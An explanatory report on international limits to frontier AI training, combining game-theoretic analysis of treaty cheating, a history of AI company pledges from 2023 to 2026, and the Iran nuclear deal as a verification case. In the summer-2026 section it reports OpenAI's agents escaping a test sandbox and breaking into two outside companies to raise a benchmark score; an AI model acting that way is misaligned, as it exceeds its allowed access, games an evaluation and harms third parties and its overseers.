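# Limits on frontier AI training: why states would break them and what enforcement would take

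## Why each state gains by exceeding a limit on AI training

Proposed limits on frontier AI training would stop developers from building AI systems beyond a certain scale or level of ability. Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given time, and a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. Supporters of limits fear that a far more capable system could escape human control, or could give its owner overwhelming military and economic power. A government can restrain the companies on its own territory but not those abroad, so many proposals call for an agreement between states. As with arms control agreements, each member state may do best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

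A developer trains an AI model by feeding data into a network with a very large number of adjustable values, measuring how far the output is from the target, and repeatedly adjusting the values to shrink the error. The whole process is called a training run. Its size is the total number of additions and multiplications it uses, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute means this computing work or the chips that do it. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the arithmetic common in training, and analysts use its speed as a unit, the H100-equivalent, for counting other AI chips. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would need just under twelve days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the size above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra safeguards. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

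Proposed limits on AI training include compute caps, capability ceilings and pauses. A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. It is fairly easy to check, since the number of chips and the hours they run put an upper bound on the total, but it loosens over time as developers learn to get more ability out of the same compute. A capability ceiling forbids systems that can do certain things, however little compute went into them. It does not loosen, but testers can detect a breach only after the developer has built the model. A pause stops the development of stronger systems for an agreed period. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival powers and describes a laboratory as using the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. Only the training would have to stop, so a busy data centre in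 a pausing country does not show whether that country is complying.

### Collaboration and coordination

Whether a limit can hold depends on the kind of problem it solves. Arthur Stein's 1982 article *Coordination and collaboration*, reprinted with small changes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990), distinguishes coordination problems from collaboration problems. In a coordination problem, states want to avoid some outcome, such as an air disaster, and several arrangements would prevent it. Once they have settled on one, nobody gains by leaving it. For example, air traffic control uses English as its fallback language, and a pilot who ignores the convention endangers his own aircraft. States do sometimes depart from such a convention to push the others towards a different one, even though this harms them too. They do so openly, since a secret departure would put no pressure on the others.

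In a collaboration problem, by contrast, all the states gain from shared restraint, but each gains more by dropping its own restraint while the others keep theirs. Stein's main example is arms control. Another is the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing deal whose members policed one another closely because each could profit by cheating. The two problems differ in whether a state would gain by departing in secret. A country would gain a better model by secretly training above the cap, but it would gain nothing by secretly adopting a different format for AI safety reports.

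The two kinds of problem call for different institutions. Stein thinks a convention is enough for coordination, whereas collaboration requires the parties to define cheating, make sure they can see it, and write down how they will check. Duncan Snidal drew a similar contrast in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), complaining that scholars had come to treat the collaboration problem as the only one. Snidal found that the two problems have different implications for how formal, stable and adaptable an arrangement will be. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin (1992) concluded that multilateral arrangements, in which many states accept the same general principles, are a feasible and efficient answer to coordination problems but a poor one to collaboration problems. On that reasoning, a broad declaration on AI, open to every government, would be much better suited to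 shared technical standards than to a cap.

### The payoffs

The collaboration problem has a standard form in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to keep a limit or exceed it. Call a state's payoff T when it breaks the limit alone, C when both comply, R when both race, and S when it complies alone. The order T > C > R > S defines the dilemma. Gan gives each letter a value:

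| | State B complies | State B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | A gets C = 2.5, B gets C = 2.5 | A gets S = 0.6, B gets T = 3.2 |
| **State A breaks the limit** | A gets T = 3.2, B gets S = 0.6 | A gets R = 1.0, B gets R = 1.0 |

Gan calculated these numbers from a short formula, using inputs that were chosen rather than estimated, to show what conditions would produce the dilemma. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control over advanced AI at a further 4. If both pause or both race, they expect to share control equally, so survival with shared control is worth 3 to each. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both comply, each gets 90 percent of 3, less 0.2, which is 2.5. A country that breaks the limit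 alone gets 80 percent of 5, less 0.8, which is 3.2. The same calculation gives each country 1.0 if both race, and gives 0.6 to a country that pauses while its rival advances. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

If state B complies with the limit, state A gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by breaking it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 0.6 by complying and 1.0 by joining the race. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons in the same way, so each gets 1.0 when both could have had 2.5 by complying. This can happen even if neither state is reckless or hostile and both sincerely prefer the agreement to the race.

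The incentive to exceed the limit comes mainly from the payoff T, most of which is the value of control. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and that stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. If both assumptions hold, a head start grows, which could make control very valuable.

The argument depends on the assumed ordering of payoffs, and modest changes to that ordering produce a different game. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complained that the theory gives no guidance on what states prefer, so most of the argument lies in the choice of payoffs. If governments care only about their lead over the other side, joint compliance and a joint race are both worth zero to each of them, and they have no common interest to protect. Stein makes the general point that states seeking only relative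 gains have no use for an agreement. The game also changes if a breakout, an attempt to gain a decisive lead by breaking the limit before others can stop it, is dangerous enough. In Gan's formula, once the risk of catastrophe from a single state's breakout passes 34 percent, the payoff from breaking the limit alone (T) falls below the payoff from joint compliance (C). Each state would then comply if it could be sure the other was complying, and the agreement would need to provide little more than reassurance.

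Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. On that view, a state gains nothing by breaking a limit, because nobody would survive to use the control it won. Gan's formula gives the same result if the risk is set at 100 percent whenever anyone advances. Breaking the limit is then the worse choice whatever the rival does, and no treaty is needed. But governments act on their own estimates. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent still expects 3.2 from breaking the limit against 2.5 from keeping it, even if its estimate is wrong. One such government is enough to undermine an agreement among states that are otherwise convinced. If the argument is true, it is a reason to spend effort persuading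 doubters, who need the same checks as before until they are persuaded.

### Repeated dealings

States deal with each other more than once, which can rescue cooperation. Suppose the two states face the same choice round after round, and each complies until the other breaks the limit, after which both race for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. At 1 the next round counts as much as this one, and at 0 it counts for nothing. A state that always complies collects

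C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A state that breaks the limit collects T once and R in every later round, which comes to T + δR / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating, and the bottom is what it loses when the other side finds out and retaliates. With Gan's numbers, the fraction is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32, so to comply, a state needs to give tomorrow only about a third of the weight it gives today. Martin adds that the threat to retaliate must be credible. It is credible in this table because a state that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to comply alone.

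How long is a round? In Fearon's version it is the time that passes before the other state detects the cheating and responds. Fearon calls this the detection lag (elsewhere the term often covers discovery alone) and writes it Δ, with r for the rate at which a state discounts the future. In the letters used here, compliance holds when

rΔ ≤ ln[(T − R) / (T − C)],

which is about 1.15 for Gan's payoffs. A government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would then keep the limit even if cheating stayed hidden for eleven years.

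That result is too generous to believe for AI, and the reason is an assumption about what happens after discovery. Both formulas suppose that the injured state can still answer, so that the cheat's payoff drops from T to R. A breakout might instead settle the matter. Let q be the chance that it succeeds before anyone answers, leaving the winner with T in every round that follows. Complying now pays only if

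δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's numbers, once q rises above 68 percent, even a perfectly patient state breaks the limit. Caring about the future no longer restrains it, because it expects to win that future by doing so. Stein had a similar worry about states in general. Cooperation without an agreement depends on the game continuing indefinitely, but states can disappear. The stakes are also so high that fear of exploitation pushes each state to defect first.

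The outcome then depends on the response window, the time others have to detect and respond to a violation before the violator benefits. Gan's game has no later rounds in which to punish a successful breakout, so its outcome depends on how much monitoring the two countries will pay for. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive in this way, but Gan assumes it would. If exceeding a cap gave only a few months' advantage in commercial software, the ordinary repeated game would apply again, and so would the undemanding figure of 0.32.

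### What an agreement has to supply

Theorists ask so much of agreements of this kind because states are tempted to collect T. The least risky way to collect it is to do something that the text does not clearly forbid, so the parties need detailed rules. The rules for a compute cap have to specify whether the count includes further training on a finished model, or the computing that an older model uses to produce training data. They also have to specify whether two runs count as one if the developer later merges the results. A state looking for an advantage will interpret vague wording on these points in its own favor, although the same wording would be good enough for a state that intends to comply.

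A state gains by cheating only until others respond, which is why monitoring matters. Fearon observes that if states could detect and answer a violation at once, there would be no short-run gain from it and no enforcement problem. Stein similarly requires that each party be sure it can detect cheating immediately. This is difficult with AI because permitted and forbidden uses run on the same chips, so an inspector who has counted the chips must still find out what they were used for.

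Gan points out that a monitoring system can reveal a secret advance and still leave the country that made it better off than if it had complied. The agreement therefore needs sanctions, and their rough size follows from the payoffs. If a state that breaks the limit alone has a probability p of incurring a penalty F, complying is at least as good when pF is 0.7 or more, the difference between the payoffs of 3.2 for violating and 2.5 for complying. F must be at least 1.4 if p is 50%, and at least 7 if p is 10%. A penalty of 7 is more than the 5 that Gan assigns to survival and sole control together. Beyond a certain point, severe penalties cannot make up for poor monitoring, because no government has that much to lose.

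Proposals for verifying AI agreements often postpone the question of how to deter violations. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with a built-in processor that can verify how they are used, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in detail how inspectors could defend such chips against tampering. In that part of the report, they assume that states can, by retaliating in some way, deter any attack they can detect, and they cover retaliation separately.

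The case for a formal organization is less direct. Somebody has to keep the records, decide whether an unexplained training run was a violation, and revise the cap when better methods make it too loose. Rival states could do all this themselves, but each would be ruling on disputes in which it had a stake, and could easily dismiss a rival's accusation. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would eventually have to keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and settle which chips the rules cover. Two parties could do without an organization more easily than they could the other requirements. The American and Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied on each side's own satellites and a small joint commission. Stein also warns that an organization does nothing for a collaboration problem if it leaves its members' choices as free as before, and gives the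 United Nations as an example.

Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. States that embargo a violator lose trade, while the deterrence protects every party, including those that go on trading, so each would rather leave the job to the others. Slantchev (2005), in *Public Goods and Institutions*, a set of university lecture notes, describes this free-rider problem as the collective version of the prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement meant to solve one dilemma can contain another. With only two parties, the injured state can't leave the punishment to others, and returning to racing is in its interest. But racing lowers the injured state's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, along with the offender's, so a government facing a small or doubtful violation has a strong reason to ignore it.

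### Bargaining over the terms

The parties must also agree on which limit to enforce. Fearon argues that it is a mistake to sort problems into coordination or collaboration, because nearly every attempt at cooperation involves a bargain over terms followed by a problem of enforcement. AI limits fit this description well, since many caps are possible. A pause that freezes two countries where they stand preserves the leader's lead, so the follower would prefer one that began after it had caught up.

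In Fearon's model two states prefer different deals and each holds out, paying the costs of having no agreement, until one gives in. Label the deals x and y, by what each gives the first state on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two states' costs of going without a deal. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose two states must choose between two deals, each giving one state 0.6 a year and the other 0.4, and each state loses 0.5 a year until they agree. They hold out for about 1.1 years on average at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and about 2.2 years at 5 percent. Patient states can enforce an agreement more easily, but they take longer to reach one because a lasting deal gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. Better monitoring can also prolong bargaining by making enforceable a deal that otherwise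 would not be. Delay is harmful in the case of an AI limit because companies keep training while the states negotiate.

Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise, so its delays should not be taken literally. The model may be more useful for the opposite case, in which states expect that nobody can enforce any version of an agreement. They then have no reason to bargain seriously, and a state may as well accept the other side's terms at once with no intention of keeping them. If states quickly signed an AI limit that nobody could enforce, their signatures would therefore be weak evidence that they meant to keep it. In a lopsided deal, the state with the worse share is also more tempted to cheat.

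### Do states really cheat?

All of this assumes that governments break agreements because they gain from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that this is not usually the reason. In their view, states mostly keep their treaties, and most breaches come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, or from the time that large changes take. They therefore recommended clarifying the text, sharing information, settling disputes and helping states that struggle to comply. They considered sanctions rare, expensive and mostly irrelevant to the causes of breaches.

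George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that the good compliance record reflects the treaties states choose to sign. Many ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway. A deep agreement, one that takes states far from what they would otherwise do, gives them a larger incentive to cheat and so needs stronger punishment. Fearon's argument about bargaining supports this suspicion, since if states negotiate seriously only where they expect to be able to enforce the result, their record will make compliance look easier than it is. Stein's remark that most arms control agreements had provided for controlled escalation rather than reductions also supports it.

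The repeated-game condition is compatible with both sides' arguments. If a state would have stayed within a limit anyway, T equals C, the threshold is zero, and no punishment is needed. The threshold rises as the limit requires the state to give up more. The advice of Chayes and Chayes would probably work well for a compute cap set well above any run that a company has planned. A cap that stopped the leading laboratories from training their next model would require about as much change in behavior as any agreement does, and the enforcement school has the stronger argument there.

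Even under a deep limit, it would sometimes be unclear whether a violation was deliberate. Engineers would miscount FLOP, and a ministry might not know what a company on its territory was running. A party that responded to every such error by racing permanently would end the agreement over an accident, so the people judging violations would need a way to tell a mistake from a breakout within the response window.

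## Voluntary restraint by AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

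The response to the 2023 pause letter is weak evidence about how companies would behave under a better-designed limit. Nobody had an agreed way to measure whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4, and a laboratory that stopped could not have checked that its rivals had stopped too. Companies behind OpenAI could also have kept training up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI waited. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signers asked only because it already planned to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that states have a good record of complying with treaties for a similar reason, because the treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway.

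In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the seven companies promised to train less. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, officials promised to follow the commitments with an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

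Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

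Later editions made the promise more explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 security, meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it, and the company had not yet built that security, staff would compare any new model with the restricted one during training. If the new model became as capable, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

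A footnote to the same policy weakened this pledge. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then admit how high the risk was and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the 2023 version allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version. They conclude that the pledge was always conditional, although Anthropic gave many readers the impression that it was unconditional.

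On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list contains the more demanding safeguards, and of these Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both concerning models able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that matter to international security:

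- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

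Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, the case that worries most supporters of a pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company already has that freedom.

The main reason Anthropic gives for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it acted on the expectation that its rivals would continue if it paused.

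Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change too. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported to find out gave ambiguous results. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

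Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund say that before the change, Anthropic began with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and that it now begins with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change troubled them less than it did other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still regret losing the signal a pause would have sent, since Anthropic would attract much less attention by admitting high risk in a published report.

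### The summer of 2026

OpenAI paused training in July 2026. It disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced the pause, and that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. OpenAI itself suffered much of the harm from the accident, so it had a reason to stop even if nobody else did. A pledge or treaty matters most when the harm from continuing falls on other people.

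On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Most signers in 2023 had been outsiders asking the laboratories to stop, whereas these signers worked at the laboratories and some were in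 charge of them.

Two months later, on 29 September, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (how well the models' behavior fits what their developers intend) and to stop the models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors would assess this work, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports. None of the four parts limits the size or ability of the models a company may train.

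The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and still opposes federal legislation. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. His adviser David Sacks argued that existing laws would punish negligent companies, but safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the agreement's audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders.

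Khanna's change would matter a good deal. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company ignored them. If that is right, the concerns never reached anyone with a reason to act on them against the company's wishes.

### How far governments have gone

No binding agreement between states limits the training of AI models. The European Union's AI Act binds its member states and can lead to fines. It requires developers of very large models to take precautions but does not forbid training them.

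The United States has shown that it can hold its own companies back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House and the leading companies moved to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. These measures all concern who may use a finished model, so a company could comply fully and continue training the next one.

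Talks between the United States and China have not produced a limit on AI training either. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not restrict AI developers. On 17 July 2026 Xi called for a global system of AI governance. Some prominent Chinese scientists have warned of catastrophe, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

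Such warnings do not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a government that hoped its rival would slow down first would have reason to repeat them. But they are some evidence that Chinese leaders think a race could lead to catastrophe. If those leaders saw no such risk, they would see no shared gain in a limit, and there would be nothing to negotiate.

The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. Trump published the companies' September pledge as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the term there means AI in general, so Trump was not announcing a policy on systems far beyond human ability. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*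 (Basu, 2026) summarizes that day's terms, under which the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

### The pledges against the four requirements

| | Detailed rules | Monitoring | Sanctions | Formal organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 pause letter** | One line, at GPT-4, with no way to measure it | Requested, not designed | None | None |
| **Anthropic's policy, 2025** | Named thresholds and safeguards, with an exception if rivals lag | The company's own tests; yearly outside review of procedure | Damage to reputation | Officer, board and trust within the company |
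| **Anthropic's policy, 2026** | Clear on reporting, loose on when to delay | Published risk reports; outside review in some cases | Damage to reputation | As in 2025 |
| **Joint Commitment, 2026** | Four general points | Outside auditors | None stated | A board committee in each company |
| **Pacing the Frontier, 2026** | None; signers ask for tools | To be developed | None | An international effort, unspecified |

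The pledges improved most on monitoring. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and they cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The organizations in the last column have a narrower weakness. A board committee can overrule its own managers, but it cannot decide a dispute between two companies or tell either one whether the other has kept its word.

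### What companies can and cannot show about states

Anthropic's explanation is direct testimony that a leading developer fears being the only one to comply, the worst outcome in the payoff table for two rival states. But its remaining promises suggest that, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers joint restraint to winning alone, because it promises to slow down if it has strong evidence that its rivals are equally careful. If so, Anthropic mainly needs reassurance about its rivals, and good monitoring could provide much of it. However, nobody has tested the promise, which requires little of Anthropic until every competitor meets the standard.

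The episode does not show how much competition mattered, because Anthropic also cited ambiguous tests and safeguards that it could not build alone. A company with no rivals would also have faced these problems. No company has ever been subject to a clear, verified limit, so none has broken one for gain.

It is even harder to infer from companies' behavior how states would behave. A company that slows down may lose customers and investors within months, whereas a government does not depend on its latest model to raise money. Governments worry more about security, so they might be less willing to accept a small risk of being cheated. They also have satellites, intelligence services and the power to retaliate, which AI companies lack. But a government can restrain all the companies in its country at once, and no comparable authority exists above states.

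That difference leaves room for national action before any treaty. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation. In the simplest version, companies would temporarily have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. To the usual objection that China would then win, Lifland and colleagues, who had earlier proposed an international slowdown called Plan A, reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. This would reduce the disadvantage of moving first but not remove it, since Chinese developers also do their own research, and the argument weakens as they catch up.

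### The case for pledges

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to their influence on other companies and on law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's rules, all of which require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The pledges therefore gave legislators working examples and gave companies staff and procedures for compliance. Both should help prevent breaches if Chayes and Chayes are right that many come from unclear rules and lack of capacity. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the White House document as a positive step towards a standard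 for self-regulation, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start.

This argument is strong for disclosure. Inspectors will need agreed definitions, records of training and auditors who understand the work, and these are easier to develop before an agreement than during a crisis. But legislators copied the duty to publish a framework and not the duty to stop, which Anthropic itself has since given up. Good reporting habits may make a binding limit easier to check without making any company or state more willing to accept one. Pledges may also take the place of law. The Biden administration promised legislation alongside its voluntary commitments in 2023, but in September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse while the White House collected another set of signatures.

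## Iran's nuclear deal and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have accepted far stricter limits on weapons than AI companies have on training. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to cut back its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined numerical limits with frequent inspections and a penalty that no country could veto. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors.

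### The limits on Iran

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium as a gas. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. In the debate over Iran's nuclear program, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough 90 percent uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms, not counting the time needed to build the bomb itself.

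The main limits appear in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), the US Institute of Peace's copy of the text:

- For ten years, Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1.
- For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent.
- For 15 years, it would keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms of this low-enriched gas, which contains about 202 kilograms of uranium.

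For 15 years, Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It put more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage under seal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

A short calculation shows why the deal needed limits on both machines and stockpile. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

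P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. Making 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent. It takes only about 1,470 units from 3.67 percent uranium, if the waste is as rich as natural uranium. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done more than 70 percent of the work.

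An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. At that rate Iran would have needed 14 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. The permitted stockpile could have supplied about a quarter of the material, shortening the time to just under 12 months. Before the deal Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched gas, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran would have needed about four months if it had kept that stock and cut only the number of centrifuges, and about three months if it had given up the stock but kept all 19,000 centrifuges.

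These figures are rough and leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines, but they agree with the official estimates. The Arms Control Association (2021) put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the negotiations and about 12 months under the deal.

### Inspections and the snapback

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran was complying. Its inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. The deal also called for them to monitor uranium mills for 25 years and the production of centrifuge parts for 20. To cheat, Iran would have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge workshop as well as a secret plant.

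Inspectors could also ask to see sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the agency could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do. Five votes were enough, so Iran could not block a decision even with Russian and Chinese support. Iran then had three days to comply.

A participant in the deal that believed Iran was breaking it could take the dispute through up to 35 days of talks and then notify the UN Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old UN sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the sanctions returned automatically, which diplomats called the snapback. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here vetoing the resolution would have restored them.

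A 24-day dispute over access followed by the 65-day sanctions process would have taken about three months. With a breakout time of a year, other governments would still have had most of the year to apply pressure or prepare an attack. But the snapback of sanctions applied only to Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too.

### How the deal broke down

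President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran was still complying at the time. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies reported that Iran was continuing to implement the deal and that its breakout time was still about a year.

Iran began breaking the limits openly in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, and in February 2021 it ended the daily access and short-notice inspections. By November 2024 it had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level with no practical civilian use.

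| Period | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the negotiations | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal, to early 2019 | About 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months |
| November 2024 | A week or less |

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. On 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, seven weeks before the option would have expired. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned at the end of September. The procedure worked as designed, but it did not restore the deal's limits. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran responded by moving to suspend a new agreement with the inspectors.

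Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed an initial agreement that Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But fighting continued, and in September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November Iran still refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The IAEA last measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, and no longer knows where that uranium is.

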